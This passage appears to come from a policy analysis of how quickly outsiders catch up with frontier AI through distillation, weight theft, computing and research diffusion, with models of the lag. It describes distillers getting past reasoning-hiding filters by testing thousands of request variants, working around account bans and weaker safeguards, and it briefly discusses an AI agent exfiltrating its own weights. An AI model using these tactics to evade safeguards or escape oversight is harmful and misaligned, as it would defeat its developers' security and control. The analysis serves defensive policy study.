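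He estimates that a fine-tuning set usually has around a million prompts. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are far more than that, but an agent calls the model separately at every step, so one task can produce many exchanges. If the average task took 100 steps and each step counted as one exchange, 151 million exchanges would cover about 1.5 million tasks.

Lambert also doubts that the leading open-weight models of summer 2026 were distilled from Claude Fable 5. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees about Kimi K3. He thinks Moonshot built it partly by distilling Claude, probably mostly Fable, though this was "nothing close to the whole story." The dates support Lambert's view. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, a week before GLM-5.2 came out and about five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Five weeks might be enough to add some of Fable's answers to the last stage of training, but most of the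 work on K3 must have come earlier. Distillation from older Claude models could still have been important.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven performance may be another sign of distillation. The model did well on popular benchmarks but much worse at hacking and mathematics, which could happen if it had copied another model's common behavior without gaining the underlying ability. But the same pattern would appear if its developer had trained it less on those subjects.

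In the most explicit estimate, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an openly documented model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving.

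The computing that distillation saves can be converted into time. Suppose the computing an outsider can use, counting better algorithms as well as extra chips, grows ninefold a year. Reducing the computing needed by a factor of k then shortens the lag by ln k / ln 9 years, which equals six months for a threefold saving and nearly nine for a fivefold one. With savings in that range, models that now trail by six months would have trailed by 12 to 15 months without distillation. If growth is slower, each saving equals more time. But if Lambert is right about reinforcement learning, the saving on current models may be less than threefold.

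Distillation can save much more computing when the goal is a single ability. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 cut the computing needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. An outsider who wants an agent for one harmful purpose may therefore gain more from distillation than a company trying to match frontier models on everything.

A better estimate would come from training the same student twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. Anthropic says its own experiments showed significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it doesn't give the size of the gains. A rougher estimate could come from comparing ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with DeepSeek or Moonshot. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result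 (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance is also far larger than the other two companies, so any difference between their models could come from money as easily as from distillation.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Anthropic's counts for May to July add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with the 16 million it disclosed in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the measures taken in early 2026 clearly did not stop distillation.

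The most direct measure is to hide the model's reasoning. Lambert thinks a teacher's answers would be very hard to train on without it. Anthropic now gives Claude's customers only a summary of its reasoning, and OpenAI also withholds its models' full reasoning, but both companies report that outsiders found ways to extract some of it. Anthropic caught one laboratory trying more than 12,000 variations of a request designed to do this. Nearly all of them failed, but the laboratory then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Even a filter that very rarely fails is of limited use if attackers can find the failures and repeat them.

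Hiding the full reasoning also hurts honest customers, who can't read it to see where an answer went wrong. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that lead up to the model's reasoning. This restriction could interfere with scaffolds that rewrite older parts of an agent's record.

Developers can also check who their customers are. Anthropic asks suspicious accounts to prove their identity and bans those that don't. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Some distillers use login details stolen from real companies, and those accounts may well pass an identity check. Others buy transcripts from middlemen, whose customers may not know that anyone is keeping their conversations. Anthropic has also tightened verification in its programs for students, startups and security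 researchers, because distillers exploited those programs most. The extra checks also affect some people who do defensive work.

Distillation is hard to detect from traffic volume alone. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A programmer running a few long agent tasks could make as many in a day. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability. It identified MiniMax's campaign this way before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

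Even a good detector can flag more honest users than distillers, because honest users greatly outnumber distillers. Suppose one account in a thousand is distilling, and the detector catches 90% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. About eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would then be honest.

Detection would also have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around four billion tokens of text, and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its 13 million exchanges. If Alibaba's exchanges were the same average length, its peak traffic would produce four billion tokens in about four hours. Blocking 99% of that traffic would increase the time to about 17 days.

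The clearest success came from limiting what the model would do. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect hacking solutions from Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results poor. Z.ai then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. If every comparable model had been as well protected as Fable, Z.ai might have had no useful source of solutions. But those safeguards also block legitimate work, as they did in Moonshot's coding test.

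Another approach is to alter a model's outputs so that a student model learns less from them. Anthropic said in February that it was developing such measures and that they would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. That will be hard when the answer itself is valuable. A customer who buys a program needs it to work, and a working program is also a good training example. Developers can limit the student's learning more by altering the explanation, which many customers don't need. But distillers have begun testing the quality of the outputs they collect to spot countermeasures, according to the three agencies.

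Legal penalties may have little effect on companies outside the United States. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep distilling anyway, and worries that American lawmakers could end up effectively banning Chinese open-weight models, even for people who use them legitimately.

### Broad or narrow sale

Restricting AI to bounded services doesn't stop its abilities from spreading, because distillation needs only answers, which those services supply. The narrow services Drexler originally described would have limited the spread, since a student model can learn little besides translation from a system that only translates. It can learn much more from a general model that translates, writes software and explains its reasoning.

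Outsiders can also buy help with the training itself. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Z.ai had it write training tasks and tests, and Alibaba had it help build training environments and research new model designs. Each of these jobs is a bounded service, and together they make up much of the AI research that Drexler expected services to take over.

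Developers could reveal less by running the whole scaffold on their own servers and delivering only the finished work. Customers who run a coding agent on their own computers see every command it gives and every result, which is the kind of record that can train a student model to act as an agent. If they received only the repaired program, they wouldn't see those steps, but they would also find it harder to correct the agent partway through or notice that it had done something dangerous.

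Companies could instead sell frontier services to only a few customers. Epoch AI expects this would make it hard for developers with little computing power to keep up through distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the public. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since distillers could copy Opus models in the meantime and Anthropic might not notice a trusted customer passing on transcripts.

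A leak would not have to be large. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of Kimi K3's output. At that price, four billion tokens would cost $60,000, well within a large customer's normal budget. Suppose each customer has an independent 1% chance per year of letting that much text reach an outsider. The chance of at least one leak within a year is then about 40% with 50 customers and nearly 100% with 1,000.

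Fifty organizations might include the makers of the most widely used software, but not most of the hospitals, local governments and small companies that need protection. Those groups could still benefit from patches that the 50 produced, but they couldn't use the services on their own systems. Most people would also get none of the ordinary benefits of the best AI, such as help with research or medicine, so pressure to widen access would grow the longer the restriction lasted.

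A temporary restriction gives up less. If a developer gives a new model to defenders six months before selling it widely, that delays large-scale distillation by six months, although outsiders may find a faster way to get the same abilities.

Once any company publishes a capable open-weight model, outsiders can train their own models on its answers and no longer need access to the original developer's model. They can run the published model themselves, read its full output probabilities and collect as many answers as they can afford, and no one can stop them by closing an account. American companies do this too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot did train its models on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned may have come from Claude.

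## Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, whereas distillation transfers only some of them. A single theft or leak could therefore cut the lag to zero. No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft or leak in 2025 or 2026, but Anthropic says neither it nor its competitors could reliably keep out the most capable states.

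### Why one copy is enough

A model's weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. RAND, an American research organization, calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they contain the results of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing. A thief avoids that spending and pays only for servers to run the model.

A thief who steals a model on the day its developer finishes training it has the model before paying customers do. L is then zero, and the window is only as long as the sequencing gap.

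A developer can cut off someone who has access to a model but not its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key to several of Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's document of that name. Without the weights, the contractors could not keep running the models after they lost access.

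On March 31, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a routine software update. Digital Applied reported that within hours people had copied all 512,000 lines across the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic could fix the update but couldn't get the copies back. The leak didn't include any model weights.

### Moving a large file

The size of the weights gives them some protection. The time needed to send them over a network is

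time = N × b / r

where N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits used to store each one, and r the speed of the connection in bits per second. A trillion parameters at one byte (8 bits) each make a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
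| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Developers can therefore slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic described such limits in a February 2026 risk report, where it called its weights "multi-terabyte." A three-terabyte file would take about nine months to extract at the slowest speed in the table.

Limits on how fast a server can send out data are practical because text takes up very little space. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends only 0.32 megabits per second, so a limit of one megabit per second wouldn't interfere with customers' answers. But a company whose models write a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of text in that time. A limit on the whole company's traffic would have to allow at least that much, which is too loose to protect the weights, so the limits have to apply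 close to where the weights are stored.

Slowing a theft helps only if someone is monitoring transfers. If monitoring has a 5% chance each day of detecting an unusual transfer, the chance of detection is about 99% for a transfer that takes 93 days and about 0.5% for one that takes 2.2 hours.

Network limits also don't prevent physical theft, so developers need other defenses. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. Staff with powerful accounts have to log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen login is useful, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations even if the login is valid. Other controls separate parts of the network, so that someone who breaks into one part can't easily move to the next. These measures may have weaknesses that outsiders can't assess, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls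 in the August version of its list.

Some of the same defenses would hinder an AI agent trying to copy its own weights out of the company. Anthropic's February report discusses this possibility separately as "self-exfiltration." If the agent succeeded and found somewhere to run, it would be a rogue agent outside the regime, and no outsider would have had to build it.

### Leaks so far

The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, in March 2023. Meta had announced the models in late February and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them. Within another week or so, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran a small version of LLaMA on a laptop.

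In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu to Hugging Face. People who tried it suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this. He said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which can help a developer trace a leak but doesn't stop anybody from using the model.

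Neither model was at the frontier, so neither leak cut the frontier lag to zero. Both files seem to have come from people who had received them legitimately, not from a break-in. A developer that wants to give defenders early access can reduce this risk by offering the model through an interface instead of sending them the weights.

Two incidents in October 2026 raised fears of something more serious. On October 9, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI had found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television, and officials said the engineer had put it there to record conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken any weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer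 had pleaded not guilty.

A recording of a meeting can't contain a terabyte of weights, but it could reveal a training method that helps an outsider develop a comparable model sooner. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent that.

Later that month the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours, through third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic runs a program for outside researchers to look for such flaws. It confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had overstated the intrusion's importance and never reached any weights or source code. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported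 it.

This is consistent with Anthropic keeping its business systems well separated from its weights. But Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, so the exercise can't show whether a thief who kept going would have been stopped.

The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that theft is rare. If five developers held frontier weights throughout 2025 and 2026, and each had a 5% chance of a leak per year, the chance of no leaks would be about 60%. At 20% per year, it would be about 11%. The record is evidence against very high rates of public leaks, but it is consistent with both low and moderate ones. It is even weaker evidence about secret thefts, which a victim might not notice or announce. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended treating any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident." If governments required companies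 to report such incidents, the record would be more informative.

### Security levels

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security firm whose chief executive was a co-author, says the report covers 38 distinct types of attack. The levels run as follows:

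| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
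| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Anthropic designed its security program to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The program excludes states that can combine several previously unknown software flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders," meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, so it seems to fall short of SL3 on insiders. In its August report, Anthropic added that no frontier developer can yet stop both such states and sophisticated insiders.

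*Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives a similar estimate for the industry. The speaker thought that most frontier developers had roughly completed SL2 and were working toward SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This was a personal judgment, because companies don't publish their levels.

At SL3, developers could protect their weights from hobbyists and most criminals, but not from a determined state. Reaching SL5 might take years, and stricter security would slow the developer's own researchers. If this slowdown delayed the protective services by three months, the sequencing gap would shrink by three months, which could cancel part of the benefit.

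Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. Developers keep adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. Theft also becomes more attractive as developers restrict distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures reduced the data distillers collected from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent.

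Restrictions are less effective than they would be if the routes were independent, because people who lose one route can switch to another. If four routes each succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year, closing one raises the average wait for the first success from six months to eight. But if the people using that route turn to theft and raise its success rate from 0.5 to 0.75 a year, the average wait is only about seven months.

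### How often a leak might happen

Suppose four developers hold models of the same dangerous capability, and each has a 5% chance per year of a theft or leak. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four get through a year safely is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. The chance of three safe years in a row is about 54%. With ten developers, even one safe year has only a 60% chance. Each new developer that reaches the frontier adds another place from which the weights could escape, even if it joins the services regime and obeys every rule.

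The risks may not be independent, since developers share suppliers and use much of the same software. If every leak came from a flaw that exposed all four developers, the chance of a year without a leak would be 95%, but a single failure would release four models. If each developer has a 5% risk, the chance of a year without a leak is at least 80%, regardless of how the risks are related.

Nobody knows whether 5% is the right figure, but it helps show when theft matters most. If outsiders would get an equivalent open-weight model after six months anyway, a combined leak risk of 19% a year shortens their average wait only to about 5.7 months. If a services regime somehow extended the wait for open-weight models to five years, the same risk would shorten the average to about 3.1 years. Leaks therefore have little effect on the short lags of 2026, but they would seriously limit any plan to keep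 frontier models restricted for years.

### A state that keeps its copy

In these averages, every theft counts as giving the model to all outsiders. But a state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, because publishing them would give up its advantage over rivals and might reveal how it got in. The theft would then cut that state's lag to zero without changing anyone else's.

By the strict definition, the services-only window closes once that state builds a comparable agent, because the agent is outside the regime. The danger differs from that of a public leak because only a few governments are likely to be able to carry out such a theft, and governments have their own reasons to keep an agent under control. After a public leak, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, including people who are careless or want to cause harm. With thousands of people trying, somebody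 will probably remove the safeguards and give the model an open-ended goal.

A public leak would at least alert defenders, who could then deploy whatever protections they had ready ahead of schedule. Organizations that the developer had excluded could also use the leaked model for defense. If a state stole the model secretly, it would have the model while most of those organizations did not. Defenders might continue a two-year program without knowing that the state they were preparing for already had the model.

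A secret copy can also become public later. The state has to guard the weights from its own insiders and other states' spies, and it may be worse at this than the original developer. If the state's risk of a leak is also 5% a year, the chance of a year without a public leak falls from 81% to 77%.

The state could also share the model with domestic companies, which could distill it and publish the weights of the resulting models. Outsiders could mistake this for ordinary progress by an open-weight developer, and researchers measuring the lag would see only that it had shrunk.

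## What could lengthen or shorten the lag

If nobody steals a frontier model, outsiders have to train a comparable one or wait for another developer to publish one. They can train one sooner if they have more computing power and new research reaches them quickly. A handful of companies decide whether to publish the weights of such models.

### Computing power and export controls

A developer with less computing power reaches each level of capability later, because it has to wait for training to become cheaper. In 2020 OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

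Cheaper training lets more developers match existing abilities, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap with the leaders, because the richest developers also get more for their money. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown add that these developers can extend their lead by spending more each year and keeping their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

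The calculation that converts distillation's savings into time also converts a shortage of computing into a delay. If outsiders have 1/k of the leader's effective computing (chips and better algorithms combined), and both grow by a factor of g each year, then

lag = ln k / ln g years

With ninefold annual growth, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing trails by almost 13 months. If budgets stayed constant and training became cheaper at the rate of the GPT-3 example, the same developer would trail by two years. Leading open-weight models trail by about six months, so their developers either have far more than a tenth of the leaders' computing or make up the difference through distillation and borrowed ideas.

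The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. By the formula, a restriction that halves outsiders' computing once adds about four months to the lag if computing grows ninefold a year, and nothing after that. A restriction that slows the growth of outsiders' computing lengthens the lag every year, by about 2.2 months if the leader's computing grows ninefold a year and the outsiders' grows only sixfold. Export controls therefore have a large effect only if they keep working for years, and they do little about chips that outsiders already own.

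### Where small budgets catch up

Some abilities eventually stop depending on who has the most chips. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models, whose training budgets grow exponentially, with "meek" models, whose training budgets stay constant. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective computing power behind meek models by a factor of *a* each year. Frontier models benefit from the same improvements and from growing budgets, so their effective computing power grows by a larger factor, *b*.

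Let P(C) be the performance that a model reaches with effective computing C, starting from C₀. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure of performance meek if

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

A measure of performance is "meek" if the frontier's extra spending gives it no lasting advantage on that measure. Every measure with an upper limit is provably meek. An exam score can't exceed 100%, for example, so the frontier model gets close to the limit first and the cheaper model follows. Under mild conditions, a measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of computing. Log log C grows extremely slowly, since squaring C adds only 0.69 to it.

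Time horizons are not meek. If a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, and any error ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task, without limit. The error rates in this example are invented:

| | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
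| Frontier model, early | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Cheaper model, early | 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 steps |
| Frontier model, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |
| Cheaper model, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |

The frontier model's advantage shrinks from four percentage points to one on the short task, but grows from about 550 steps to more than 6,200 when measured by task length. Both results describe the same two models, so whether small developers are catching up depends on the measure.

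Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangers have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Small developers would eventually cross such a threshold, and export controls could only delay this. Other dangers may keep growing as models improve, for example because an attacker can handle more targets or an agent can adapt better to active defenders. Both patterns could apply to a rogue agent, which might need a minimum level of ability to pose a threat and then keep benefiting from more ability with no obvious limit.

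Even on a measure where the performance gap between small developers and the frontier disappears, the lag in months keeps growing. If effective computing grows ninefold a year at the frontier and threefold for a developer on a constant budget, the small developer needs two years to reach what the frontier reached in one, and six years to reach what it reached in three. Defenders would therefore have longer to prepare for agents built by small developers, especially if the dangerous ability appears late. This applies less to companies like Moonshot, whose budgets also grow.

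The theory is also about the long run. The gap on a meek measure usually widens before it narrows, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time. Secret algorithms would delay convergence further, but would prevent it only if shared progress stopped completely.

### Faster research at the frontier

AI now helps with AI research, which could put the frontier further ahead of everyone else. METR staff studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

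METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

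To double the overall pace of AI progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If each matters equally, research speed is proportional to the square root of labor times experimental compute, so labor has to increase four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the figure for late 2026 is about ten, because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

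Under the same assumption, a follower with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the leader's computing power for experiments would work half as fast. AI labor would speed up both companies, but it wouldn't remove the leader's advantage in chips.

OpenAI's records also show rapid progress in reducing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

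This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the sudden drop came after OpenAI fixed a two-year failure to scale up pretraining and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. If so, much of the acceleration was a one-time catch-up.

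The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist similarly doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of the same advance a year later. METR estimates that AI does cause most of the current speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. If nostalgebraist is right, even a leading company took about a year to benefit fully from a widely known advance.

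### When a faster frontier changes the lag

A faster frontier can widen the capability gap while the lag in months stays the same. Edwards and Emberson's figures for early 2026, a lag of four months and a gap of eight points, imply that the frontier was gaining about two points a month. If it doubles that speed to four points a month, and followers later double theirs too, the result depends on how much later:

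| Followers speed up after | Eventual gap | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 8 points | 2 months |
| 4 months | 16 points | 4 months |
| 12 months | 32 points | 8 months |
| Never | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

In the second row, followers get the speed-up four months later, as they do everything else, so the lag doesn't change. Defenders with exclusive access to frontier services would have much better tools than outsiders, but the speed-up wouldn't give them more time to use those tools.

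Faster progress also shortens the sequencing gap. If protective services arrive 24 points before models good enough for dangerous agents, defenders have a year if models improve by two points a month and six months if they improve by four. Some protective work would speed up as well, but pouring concrete, replacing old equipment and passing laws probably wouldn't keep pace.

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," so it evidently thinks secrecy can still slow them down. But the speed-up could reach them anyway, because employees change companies and independent researchers often rediscover the same methods. Outsiders can also buy research help, as Alibaba did when it used Claude to research new model designs, or wait for an open-weight model good enough to do the work. If Anthropic's speed-up depends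 on models of mid-2026 quality, a lag of six or seven months would give outsiders their own AI researchers of that quality by early 2027.

Past advances have spread more and more quickly. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer finds a new way to improve its models, jumps ahead, and then loses its lead as others work out what it did. By their measurements, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to surpass Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the agent era. The catch-up time was six months when measured from GPT-5.2 instead, a model from about the same time. The researchers also find that the catch-up time halves with each era, though three eras are too few to support a forecast.

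### Who decides to publish

A model that matches a closed one becomes open-weight only when somebody publishes its weights. Publishing them can help a company that trails the leaders attract users, and can make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. Cloutier and colleagues describe fears that cheap, capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy frontier developers' profit margins. This threatens a company like Meta less, because it makes its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

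Publishing also lets other companies supply the chips. A Chinese developer short of hardware can have American hosts run its model for American customers, many of whom would not send their data to China anyway. The developer may still earn money through its license terms. Meta's license for Muse Spark Open requires large companies to make a separate agreement, and Lambert says that other prominent developers use similar terms to get a share of hosts' revenue. Export controls could therefore inadvertently encourage Chinese companies to publish.

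These reasons weaken as a company approaches the frontier and can charge a high price for its best model. In October 2026 Meta announced Muse Wonder but kept it closed. Lambert ranks it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Days after the announcement, Meta published the weaker Muse Spark Open, probably an older Muse Spark model with extra safety training. Chinese companies have made similar choices. In 2025 Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed while publishing smaller ones, and ByteDance sold its main Doubao models only as a service.

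Muse Spark Open was also part of a return to open weights by American companies. The startup Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in the same week. Lambert writes that the two models cut the gap between American and Chinese open models roughly in half, and that without them, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. American companies have a commercial reason to keep releasing open weights, because Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance.

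By December the lag depended less on Chinese companies than it had a few months before. At release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing, the shortest lag among the year-end releases would have been nearly four months longer. That is a large effect for a few companies' decisions, but the lag would still have been less than six months.

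Each additional publisher makes a long lag less likely. If two companies could publish a model with some dangerous capability, and each had an independent 80% chance of holding it back, there would be a 64% chance that both did. With five companies, the chance that all held back would fall to 33%. A company that keeps its weights private could also use the model to build an agent itself, if it is outside the services regime.

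Closed developers can also lengthen the lag by waiting to release their models, at least for defenders with early access. Until a model is released, others can't use it, so they can't distill or study it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it.

### When the leader slows down

Some leading developers are considering deliberate limits on their own progress. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that each developer stay within a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Developers could use the wait to find better training methods and then move faster once the limit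 rose.

A services regime might slow its members' AI development as a side effect. Sales of agents bring in much of the revenue that pays for frontier developers' chips, so banning those sales would leave less money for the next model.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens when a leader slows down but its follower doesn't. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. If the leader stops and the fraction is d, the share of the gap that remains after n months, before counting the follower's own research, is

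(1 − d)ⁿ

In Gan's baseline, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. About half of the gap would remain after six months, a quarter after a year and 7% after two years. Diffusion alone would never close the gap completely, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so the follower has to close the rest through its own research.

In the baseline, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the leader had kept going, the follower would have reached the same level in six months, because it could have kept copying new ideas. Stopping therefore gives defenders twice as long before outsiders reach that level, but the leader has no lead left at the end of the year.

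A leader that slows down without stopping keeps a smaller lead. Let v be its speed, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the monthly rate of diffusion. With constant speeds, Gan shows that the gap settles at

G = (v − a)/δ

Dividing by v gives the lag in months, (1 − a/v)/δ. The table uses illustrative values of one point a month for the follower's own research and 10% a month for diffusion:

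| Leader's speed (points a month) | Gap | Lag | Time to catch up if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 points | 9 months | 23 months |
| 5 | 40 points | 8 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 10 points | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 0 points | 0 months | 0 months |

If the leader slows from five points a month to two, the lag eventually falls from eight months to five. At first it grows, reaching about ten months for the level the leader has reached when the slowdown begins, because the follower has less new work to copy. After about eight months of slower progress, the lag is back to eight months, and it then keeps shrinking. A regime could therefore gain time by slowing down briefly when its members reach a dangerous level, but it would lose time by slowing down for years beforehand.

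In the first two rows, by contrast, doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the gap in capability but adds only one month to the lag. In this model the lag can never exceed 1/δ, or ten months here, however fast the leader goes.

Reducing diffusion lengthens the lag more. When Gan halves it in the full model, the catch-up time after a stop rises from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which stands in for chip restrictions, raises it to 13.3. These changes aren't equally difficult, and Gan doesn't model what they would cost.

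The 10.6% is also an assumption. Gan chose it to fit a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up. Actual diffusion could be faster if the leader keeps selling its best model while it waits, because outsiders could keep distilling that model.

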